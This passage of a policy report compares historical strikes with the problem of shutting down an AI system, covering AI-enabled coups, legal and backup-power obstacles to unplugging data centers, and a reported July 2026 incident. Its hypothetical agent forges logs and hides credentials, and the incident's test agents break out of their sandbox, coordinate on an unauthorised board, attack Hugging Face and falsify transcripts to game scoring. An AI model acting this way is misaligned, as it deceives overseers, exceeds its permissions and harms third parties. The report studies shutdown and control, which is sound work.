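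### Intimidation, support and the fall of the Executive

The power workers were few, but they had a lot of help. Strikers and paramilitaries blocked roads with hijacked vehicles. The police often cleared a road only after workers had tried to get through in the morning and gone home. Postal deliveries stopped when postal workers were intimidated. On 21 May the general secretary of Britain's Trades Union Congress led a march back to work at the shipyard and the factories of east Belfast. About 200 people joined, and a hostile crowd assaulted some of them despite the police and soldiers on either side.

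Not everyone who stayed at home did so out of fear. The Department of Commerce, which had reason to blame intimidation, acknowledged that the strike had substantial working-class support in Protestant areas. Support grew after the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, referred to "spongers" in a broadcast on 25 May. He meant the UWC and its supporters, but most Protestants took it as an insult to them all, and some wore small sponges in their lapels the next day. According to Anderson, many Protestants held the Executive responsible for the harm by the time the strike ended.

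The UWC could choose who received fuel, which it could not do with electricity, because tanker drivers could choose which filling stations to supply. It issued permits to people it considered essential, but its list left out many who were. It allowed fuel to farmers but not to the firms that made and delivered animal feed, and to doctors but not to the ancillary staff hospitals depended on. Many people in responsible positions then helped to correct the list, which improved supplies and made the UWC look more like a government.

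On 27 May the army took over 21 filling stations and a refinery so that civil servants could distribute fuel to essential users. The refinery's morning shift found soldiers in control and left. Nobody could pump fuel into the tankers until late afternoon, because the standby generator was hard to operate. Meanwhile, a minister had decided that any motorist could buy £1 worth of petrol, which produced long queues and ended the plan to serve only essential users. The UWC replied that the army could now supply everything else, including bread and milk, and that Ballylumford would close at midnight.

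Brian Faulkner, the chief executive, resigned the next day, after the British secretary of state refused to meet the UWC. His unionist colleagues resigned with him, which ended the Executive, and Northern Ireland returned to direct rule from London. The British government never negotiated with the strikers, but the Belfast government, which needed unionist votes and had no army, gave way.

Melaugh lists the alienation of the Protestant community first among the reasons the 1974 strike succeeded, followed by the support of workers in electricity, gas and petrol distribution, and a "shambolic" British response. Loyalists tried similar stoppages a couple of times before 1974 and several times afterwards, and most failed or achieved little. That history makes it hard to believe Kelly's original idea that the power workers could have succeeded alone.

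### The American air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and guide them in and out of airports. In 1981 most American controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, and belonged to the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO). Every day 14,000 commercial flights carried about 800,000 passengers, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a history of the strike. Hospitals relied on aircraft for blood supplies and factories for spare parts. The controllers expected that grounding these aircraft would strengthen their position.

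In June, union leaders and the government agreed on a contract with wage rises of up to 11%, but the members rejected it and went on strike on 3 August. Strikes by federal employees were illegal, and President Ronald Reagan ordered the controllers to return within 48 hours or lose their jobs, according to EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike*. Airways' *The PATCO Is Decertified* reports that he dismissed 11,345 of them on 5 August and barred them from federal service for life.

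The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the system that August and September. Its report, *Air Traffic Control System*, says about 11,400 of a workforce of 17,272 went on strike. After the walkout, the system could handle between 75% and 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. Investigators surveyed 45 facilities, interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors, and concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic safety procedure to keep aircraft flying. They assessed only the first two months, so they could not know how the remaining staff would cope with a longer period of strain.

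The FAA replaced the strikers with about 5,900 people, roughly half the number who had walked out: 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. At first the government cut about 7,000 flights and kept roughly 50% of the schedule. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* reports that traffic was back to 75% of its normal level within two days of the walkout. Traffic recovered quickly because the airlines and the FAA knew PATCO's history and had made detailed plans long before the strike.

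PATCO had thought the strike could work if every member took part, but not every member did. According to a later account described in UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*, the public blamed the union for the inconvenience, which the account compares to that of a petrol shortage or a natural disaster. The FAA began taking applications for the vacant jobs on 17 August, and in October the union lost its legal right to represent controllers.

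### Why one strike worked and the other did not

Both groups did skilled, essential work, and the controllers were better organised. But the FAA already had people who could do the controllers' work, because control tower supervisors knew how to direct aircraft and military controllers did a similar job every day. In Northern Ireland, nobody outside the electricity service knew how to run Ballylumford, and the managers who did know refused to work beside soldiers.

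Air traffic was also easier to reduce than electricity. The FAA chose which flights to cancel, and passengers could postpone a trip or drive, so running only 75 per cent of flights was a nuisance that the United States could tolerate for months. In Northern Ireland, the electricity service could only rotate the blackouts, and when a district lost power, so did its pumping station. With electricity at 40 per cent, the sewers were under threat within two weeks.

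Public opinion and the state's resolve made the difference between the two strikes larger. The American strike was illegal, the public blamed the strikers, and Reagan had direct authority over the staff who remained. Faulkner was losing his own community's support and depended on London for troops. These political differences were partly results of the practical ones, so it is hard to know how much they mattered by themselves. If most flights had stopped for a month, Americans might have blamed Reagan too.

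The lesson for anyone cutting a machine's power is that they also have to keep it off. One operator may be able to disconnect a site in a moment, which is easier than organising a strike. But if the owner can quickly find someone else to reconnect it, the operator will have caused only a brief interruption, and will probably lose his job for it.

### Positional power and Veblen's engineers

Positional power is the leverage workers have because other work stops when theirs does. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure it in work that others edited after he died in 1980, including *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (Perrone, 1983). He used input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. If many industries need electricity and few need umbrellas, a strike by electricity workers can disrupt far more production than a strike by umbrella makers,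 even if there are more umbrella makers.

New Politics' *In Search of Worker Strategy* reports that Perrone found positional power had some effect on wages but little on how readily workers went on strike. The measure relies on an input-output table, which shows what would be lost if a service stopped but not how easily an employer could find other people to provide it. Air traffic controllers had plenty of positional power in 1981 but lost their strike.

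Sixty years earlier, the American economist Thorstein Veblen had made a much bolder claim about a much smaller group. *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) described industry as a set of interlocking mechanical processes, each dependent on the rest. In his account, engineers and other technical experts kept industry running, while financiers, who understood little of it, held back production to keep prices high. He argued that a general strike by the experts would involve "no more than a minute fraction of one per cent" of the population, yet would quickly bring down the old order.

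People who quote this line usually leave out his qualifications. He wrote that industry was still loosely enough connected to run tolerably well despite a good deal of disorder. He believed that the technicians could disable the country's industry by themselves in a few weeks. But unless the public at least tolerated the strike, and workers in transport and the main industries actively backed it, he thought the technicians would be unable to run the system on new terms and would achieve only "a transient period of hardship and dissension".

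Veblen did not expect such a strike, and he told the owners of industry that they were safe for now. He argued that several thousand technicians would have to cooperate, but they were scattered across the country and fairly contented with their jobs, and employers could dismiss them one at a time. Manual workers had little sympathy with them and cared mainly about wages. The public admired businessmen and thought of engineers as over-specialised cranks.

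No general strike of engineers followed. Stabile (1986), in *Veblen and the Political Economy of the Engineer*, asks why such a radical thinker placed his hopes in such a conservative profession. He answers that engineers shared Veblen's belief that business methods made production inefficient. But their remedy was scientific management, a more systematic way of running the same companies.

The 1974 strike met Veblen's conditions quite well. The technical staff at Ballylumford did not lead the strike, and Melaugh lists power station technicians among its early opponents, but the government could do nothing without them. The strikers also had the support of transport workers and the tolerance of much of the public, both of which Veblen thought indispensable. Even so, they replaced one government with another that they had not chosen.

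### A simple model of leverage under automation

Automation changes how many people a service needs. The following model is this report's own and is only a way of thinking about that effect. Let N be the number of people needed to run a service normally, and let R be the number of replacements who could do the work before stocks and the public's patience run out. If everyone walks out, the service suffers only if N is greater than R.

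We also assume that output is proportional to the number of people at work. After a complete walkout, output is R/N of normal. If only k people leave, N − k + R people are at work, so output falls to half of normal when k = N/2 + R. The table uses R = 50 throughout.

| People needed (N) | Output if all of them walk out | People who must leave to halve output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5,050 |
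| 1,000 | 5% | 550 |
| 200 | 25% | 150 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 60 | 83% | Not possible |
| 50 | 100% | Not possible |
| 0 | 100% | Nobody left to leave |

As N falls from 10,000 to 100, the number of people who can halve output falls from 5,050 to 100. A hundred people can agree on a plan far more easily than five thousand, so automation at first makes it easier for a small group to stop the service. Below 100, even a unanimous walkout can't halve output, because the replacements fill most of the jobs. At 50 a walkout has no effect, and at zero there are no workers left to strike.

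The turning point depends on R, which would not stay fixed in practice. If the last 60 people have rare skills and only five others could learn the work in time, a walkout by all 60 cuts output to about 8%, and a walkout by 35 halves it. The last few technicians in an automated system might therefore be very powerful until shortly before they became unnecessary. But the automation that lowers N may also supply replacements, since software that can do one technician's job can be copied to do the next one's.

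The two strikes expose other simplifications. In 1974, sending in soldiers as replacements would have done more harm than good, because it would have driven out technicians. In 1981, the government lowered N by cancelling flights. That year 5,900 people, in place of 17,272, handled at least three-quarters of the traffic. If output had been proportional to headcount, they would have handled about a third. Managers who can choose what to drop may keep a service going with surprisingly few people.

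For AI systems, N is the number of people who keep the chips, data centers and electricity supply working. Estimates vary widely, but N is plainly not zero today. An owner who expected trouble could reduce it, or train replacements in advance as the FAA did, without any help from the machines.

### When a few people command the machines

The same fall in N could help a small group that already holds power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that people who seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the administration going, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems and robots did this work and obeyed one leader, a handful of people, or even one person, could take control without that cooperation, even in an established democracy.

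Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this might happen. A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him. Developers could build AI systems that pass every test but are secretly loyal to the head of the company, and an army might then buy them. Or a few people could keep exclusive control of the most capable systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They recommend rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the best systems so that no single group controls them.

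Northern Ireland shows why the loss of this check is hard to judge. If machines could have run Ballylumford, the authorities could have kept the power on and perhaps saved an elected power-sharing government from a strike that armed groups enforced. But a leader who had cancelled elections could have used the same machines to defeat a strike by people demanding a vote. Workers can use their leverage badly, but they would still have it if a usurper ignored the courts and the constitution.

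A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where the argument appeared, raises the main objection. Anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI systems to carry it out, and cannot easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems are misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, they could take power for themselves. The commenter grants that if AI systems seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, this would be evidence that they did as they were told.

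The objection casts doubt on who would end up in charge, which gives a would-be dictator a good reason to hesitate. It is less comforting to everyone else, since people whose work nobody needs would have no more leverage over the machines than over the dictator. An automated army could also face a strike like the one at Ballylumford if people still ran the power stations that supplied it. To prevent that, a leader would have to automate the power stations too, or keep enough of their technicians loyal or afraid.

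## Cutting power to a known American data center

American officials who wanted to stop an AI system by cutting its power could find plenty of people who know how to disconnect a data center, but it is unclear who could lawfully make them do it. In Northern Ireland in 1974, by contrast, the authorities wanted to restore electricity and could not find enough people who knew how.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if the US government concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped the control of the company that runs it. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. If the private firms involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and disconnecting the site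 from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

Colgan and his colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail to stop the machine, including the difficulty of locating the AI system, backup power at data centers, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

### The case in which a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately capable system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer cannot shut down with software. They do not base their argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials in such an emergency might quickly disregard the law.

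In the example, a developer licenses one of its most capable models to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data center, a building that houses computers for many customers. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to operate or stop the agent.

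Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra login credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders do. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

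This machine is much more ordinary than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's escape story. It depends on one building's electricity, and a technician there could stop it in minutes if he knew what it was doing. Colgan and colleagues distinguish a loss of control from misuse and from ordinary breakdowns, which have owners whom officials can order to act. The agent in their example also has an owner, as does the building, but neither owner knows that something is wrong.

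A power cut helps only if the agent cannot quickly start again elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. If an agent can re-establish itself before people detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work. Backup power lengthens the delay, so a cut to the grid connection succeeds only if:

time to notice + time to obtain the order + time on backup power < time the agent needs to move

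Suppose that people take three weeks to notice the agent and three days to obtain an order, and that the site has two days of backup power. The agent then has 26 days to move. Removing the backup power would reduce this only to 24, so earlier detection would help far more. Once people notice the agent, however, backup power accounts for two of the five remaining days, throughout which the agent can do harm.

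Copying the weights would take little of that time. A one-terabyte file can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The agent would probably need longer to find enough suitable chips and a way to use them without their owner noticing.

### From a request to a court order

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the electricity last on their ladder of possible responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

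| Step | Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
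| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the colocation operator | Officials miss a connection, or lack a suitable legal power |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

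Some of these failures have begun to appear in tests. Colgan and colleagues report signs that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and say that agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

Officials would turn to the grid only after the earlier steps had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways those steps could fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it might be unable to act. The AI system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control.

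A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. It could also interfere with the computers that would carry out the order. Having six responses therefore gives less protection than it seems. If each had a 20% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all six would fail about once in 15,600 cases. But if a single cause, such as a system skilled at deception, defeated them all together, they could fail as often as one time in five.

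If a data center operator refuses to act, a court could order it to, though this would take time. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order quickly, sometimes without hearing the other side, but the applicant must show that immediate and irreparable harm is likely. That could be difficult in the colocation example, because each victim might have seen only a suspicious login or an odd invoice, while the firm could produce logs with no sign of misbehavior by its agent.

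A court order to the data center operator would be more useful than one to the electricity company. The operator controls both the incoming supply and the backup generators, and can usually switch off one customer's machines without affecting anyone else's. The electricity company can only disconnect the whole building, which would cut off the supply to every customer, and the generators could still start.

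Officials have already stopped AI models without cutting their power. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #173*, the White House shut down Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 by imposing export controls. The administration cited a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, calls the legal grounds on which governments can order a technology shut down "muddled and fragmented".

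The shutdown of the two Claude models suggests that officials don't always move slowly. A government willing to use an export law this way could stop a commercial model without first proving anything in court. But Anthropic controlled its own models, so it could obey. In the colocation example, the developer has no control over the agent, and the firm that does control it believes nothing is wrong.

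### Finding the right machines

Colgan and colleagues consider the sites where companies serve models (run them for active use) rather than the sites where they train them. Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

It can be hard to identify which data center is running the agent. A company's largest training site is easy to find, but a rented room in a colocation building is inconspicuous, and the electricity company sees only the building's total demand, which doesn't show which tenant is running which program. Investigators could follow the deployer's bills to the machines it rents. But if the agent had also rented computers under the credentials it created, they would have to find and trace those accounts separately.

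An agent may also depend on computers in several places. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that people need to distinguish the model from its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. If someone shuts down one model, the harness can send its requests to another company's model. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and may run across multiple computers. He concludes that the only guaranteed way to stop it is to shut down the whole internet.

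Nguyen is right that cutting power to the model's data center may leave the harness running somewhere else, but his conclusion doesn't hold in every case. A harness still needs a computer and an account with a company that will answer its requests, and companies can close accounts. In the colocation example, the firm trained its model specially for cyber operations, so a replacement model might refuse the work or do it worse. A power cut could therefore make an agent much less dangerous without ending it, and anyone deciding whether to order a cut would need to know which part of the agent made it dangerous.

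### What happens when the grid connection fails

If a large data center loses its grid connection, its batteries usually need to carry the load for only minutes before the generators take over. Someone using a chatbot on those machines might not notice the outage.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. According to Gadget Review's *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers*, a fault on a high-voltage line in February 2025 caused 40 data centers in Northern Virginia to stop drawing about 2,000 megawatts (MW) from the grid at the same time. No official had ordered the change. Quartz (2026), citing an incident report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, describes data centers in Fairfax County switching to generators at once.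 Grid operator PJM and the local utility then had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts.

A sudden loss of demand can endanger a grid because power stations end up producing more electricity than people are using, and operators have to reduce supply very quickly. PJM's Mike Bryson worries about losing 3,000 or 5,000 MW of demand at once. A grid operator could probably disconnect a single 100 MW site without trouble, but disconnecting a campus of several gigawatts, or many sites together, would take planning, even in an emergency.

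The federal government has also deliberately moved data centers onto backup power. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that during a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could have more grid electricity for air conditioning. This reduced the load on the grid without stopping the machines. The same generators would keep the machines running if someone cut the grid power to stop them.

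How long the backup lasts depends on how much fuel the site stores and how much electricity it uses. For example, a site that needs 100 MW and has enough diesel for 48 hours can generate 100 × 48 = 4,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and we assume that the generators turn 40% of it into electricity, so they need about 250 litres per MWh. The site therefore stores around 1.2 million litres and burns 25,000 litres an hour.

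The data center would need 600,000 litres of fuel a day to keep running at full load beyond the second day. That is 20 deliveries a day if each tanker carries 30,000 litres. Officials who could not shut off the generators might therefore still stop the site by forbidding the deliveries, but they would also need legal power over the fuel companies.

The fuel would last 48 hours if the site kept everything running. If the operator, or software controlling the building, switched off most of the machines, the fuel would last much longer.

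| Load kept running | How long 4,800 MWh lasts | Diesel needed per day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 MW | 2 days | 600,000 litres |
| 50 MW | 4 days | 300,000 litres |
| 10 MW | 20 days | 60,000 litres |
| 1 MW | 200 days | 6,000 litres |

One megawatt can power several hundred modern AI chips, which is enough to serve a large model. The figures for small loads overstate how long the fuel would last, because generators use more fuel per unit of electricity when they run well below capacity, and each generator may be able to draw only on its own tank. But even if the fuel lasted 50 days instead of 200, waiting for it to run out would be far too slow in an emergency. Waiting works best against a site that is using all its machines, and an agent serving one mid-sized firm does not need a whole site.

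### Sites with their own power plants

Some companies are planning data centers that rely on the grid very little or not at all, because they want to start running them sooner than the local electricity company could connect them. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, is tracking 12 projects whose main supply is on-site power. Their announced capacity is about 10.6 gigawatts, or nearly 900 megawatts each on average, but many planned data centers open late or never open.

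At a site with its own gas plant, an order to the electricity company would achieve little or nothing. Gas normally arrives continuously by pipeline, so the plant doesn't have the two-day limit of a diesel tank and can run for as long as the gas company supplies it and the equipment works. Officials who wanted to stop the plant from outside would have to deal with the gas supplier, which has different regulators and contracts.

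An off-grid data center is not necessarily more reliable than one on the grid. In July 2026, one in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on backup diesel generators, Axios reports. AI work also strains electrical equipment because its power demand changes abruptly. Shannon Miller, the founder of the power company Mainspring Energy, told Fortune (2026) that a one-gigawatt data center uses about as much electricity as a city the size of Boston, and that half of this demand can disappear and return within seconds. An isolated power plant has only its own machines to absorb these swings, while on the grid many plants absorb them together.

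These weaknesses are little help to anyone who needs to stop a machine on a particular day, because a turbine that sometimes fails may still run throughout an emergency. The Virginia site also had a second supply ready when the first failed.

Officials have more influence before a site opens. The same Axios article reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline that was to supply fuel cells at a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus, which could delay the project by years. A state that can refuse a pipeline could presumably approve it on condition that the owner install an off switch covering every source of power. That condition would be much harder to add once the site was running and had customers.

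### Electricity law and Texas Senate Bill 6

Heatmap's report on the Brown paper, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), emphasizes electricity law, which exists mainly to keep customers supplied. In an emergency, the Federal Power Act allows the energy secretary to order power plants to run and parts of the grid to connect. State rules mostly govern when an electricity company may disconnect a customer, usually for problems such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. Neither set of rules clearly covers a customer who pays on time and has safe equipment but whose computers are attacking hospitals.

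An electricity company would therefore have good reason to hesitate. Its engineers cannot judge whether an AI system is out of control. If they disconnected a building on the orders of an official who turned out to lack the authority, the other customers in the building could sue. The company might reasonably ask for a court order, and the officials would then have to go through the slow process they were trying to avoid.

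Texas law allows something close to a power cut on command. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers electricity users with a demand of 75 MW or more at one site, though the state's regulator may set a lower threshold. Large users that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator have them disconnected when a shortage forces it to cut off customers. The law also requires large users to disclose backup generators that could meet at least half of their demand. In an emergency, the grid operator can have those users run their generators or reduce their consumption.

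The law's purpose is to protect the grid. During a shortage, a data center that switches to its own generators frees electricity for households, so the law accepts backup generation as an alternative to using less. An AI system in that data center could keep running on the generators.

Senate Bill 6 at least puts the physical means of disconnection in place and settles in advance who can use it. Legislators could extend it to a dangerous AI system by adding a new ground for disconnection and requiring the site to shut down its generators as well. They would also have to consider the 75 MW threshold, which would cover a 100 MW site but could miss the much smaller sites that Colgan and colleagues worry about. The law would not cover a site that never connects to the grid.

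Few people seem to have considered this problem when working on electricity policy. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), for example, covers only data centers' effects on electricity prices and reliability. Some security specialists want data centers to be harder to interrupt. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) called uninterrupted computing a national security priority because government and defence now rely on AI systems in data centers. Both aims are reasonable, but extra generators and fuel that protect a site from an enemy would also make it harder for an official with a shutdown order to cut its power.

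Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision, including who would shut off the generators. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The kill-switch bills in Congress, which the next section covers, would have to resolve both sets of questions to be of much use in the colocation example.

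### What staff can do and what officials can compel

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, is far more optimistic about stopping machines in one place. He told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data center "could be trivially easy", since someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection. He is much more pessimistic in his own study of an AI system spread around the world.

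Colgan and colleagues seem to disagree with Vermeer because they are answering a different question. Vermeer describes what a technician with access to the equipment can do. The technician is already inside, knows which machines belong to which customer and can switch them off whether the electricity comes from the grid or a generator. Colgan and colleagues ask what people outside the building can legally force others to do. An official has to find the building, establish legal authority, persuade a judge or company to act and deal with the backup supply.

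The same difference applies to blocking the internet connection. Staff inside the building can unplug one customer's network cables. Officials acting from outside would have to reach every carrier serving the building, and Colgan and colleagues warn that a single missed connection could be a problem.

Vermeer thinks that staff with access might not use it. Shutting down a data center stops everything else in it too, which exposes the company to legal claims and angry customers. He argues that if the people responsible for a kill switch are not liable for failing to use it, using it might never be rational for them. He also sees more obstacles to having government staff operate the switch than to having the company that runs the model do it, because the operator has to act fast and be fairly sure that using the switch is necessary.

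A simple calculation of this report's own illustrates his point about liability. Let C be the cost to the operator of shutting down, p the chance that the warning is correct, and L what the operator would have to pay if it ignored a correct warning. An operator concerned only with money shuts down if p × L is greater than C. If a shutdown would cost $5 million and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the warning is correct, it will shut down only if L is above $50 million. If the law imposes no liability for inaction, L is zero, and the operator will not shut down even if it is certain that the warning is correct.

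Legislators could change the calculation by making operators liable when they ignore a credible warning, but heavy liability would encourage operators to shut down hospitals' computers over false alarms. Legislators could also protect operators from customers' claims when they act on a credible warning in good faith, but broad protection would leave the hospitals to bear the loss. An operator could reduce C by separating its customers' power supplies, so that it could cut one customer's power and leave the others running.

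In the colocation example, the technician has no credible warning to act on until one of the victims traces the attack to his building. A stranger might then call him and claim that a paying customer's AI agent is breaking into hospitals. If he asks the customer, it will honestly tell him that its logs look normal. He could switch off the machines in a few minutes, but he would first have to believe the caller.

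## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the kill-switch bills

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking skills when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This put OpenAI in much the same position as the technician in the colocation example. Its staff could have stopped the agents at any time, but they didn't find evidence that the agents were their own until nine days after the attack began.

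Two members of Congress introduced a kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and a senator and the governor of California made their own proposals. The bill and the proposals deal mainly with the ability to stop a machine and the authority to order that it be stopped, both of which OpenAI already had.

### A test that reached a real company

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. An experimental model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI never intended to release this model, and only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

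Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

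The agents attacked Hugging Face to get better results on the test. Like Wiener's bottle factory, they did harm by pursuing an ordinary goal too far. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers online, while noze reports that METR's investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

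### Nine days to find the source

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to separate the time its staff took to notice the problem from the time they took to stop it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---:|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access | −46 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they let it continue | −14 |
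| 5 July | Staff find a serious compromise and take the affected service offline | −6 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | −4 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins to contain them | 9 |
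| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using that family of experimental models | 12 |
| 25 July | It stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | 14 |
| 29 July | It finds and shuts down one more saved version | 18 |

Nobody needed a court order or had to wait for a backup power supply to run out. Eight of the nine days before containment had passed by the time of the alert on 19 July, and even that alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

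The two companies connected the alert to the attack almost by accident. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The earlier warnings are more troubling because staff noticed signs of trouble and still did not prevent the attack. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew which test was causing the suspicious activity but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Stopping one test run would have disrupted OpenAI's work very little. On 5 July, staff switched off the compromised service and cancelled the agents' credentials. They made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later, and on 8 July agents reached the public internet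 again.

The checklist's last condition, that the machine stays off, failed here simply because people believed that they had fixed the fault.

Knowledge of the problem was also scattered within the company. One team had seen the message board in May, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A small group can therefore stop a machine only if somebody notices the problem in time, understands the danger and tells someone who is willing to act.

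### How well the switch worked

Soon after OpenAI's staff understood the problem, in the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 stores of files and messages that made up the board, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They also stopped the running tests and blocked ExploitGym from starting again. They did all this through software, without cutting power.

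By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, so the switch did nothing to end it. A faster alert might not have been enough either, because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Staff alerted at the start of those 13 hours would still have been too late to prevent the worst of it if they had taken most of a day to respond.

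Most of the other conditions for a successful shutdown were unusually easy to meet. OpenAI knew where its models ran and had full authority over them. Its report describes no agents resisting the shutdown, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers rather than the software that graded the test. This is only partly reassuring, because noze reports that agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts METR's investigators examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the records its monitors ultimately saw.

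Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that companies would be reluctant to switch off a source of revenue. In July, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models after real damage, which counts against the broadest version of that claim, but these models had no customers. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for treating the two models differently, because the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers use has safeguards that the test version lacked. In experiments after the attack, the models' tendency to break into other systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. But these results were preliminary and came from OpenAI itself, which had a strong interest in them.

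### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The draft is time-stamped 13 July, the last day of the attack and before either company had disclosed anything, so the bill could not have been a response to the attack, which later became the main argument for passing it.

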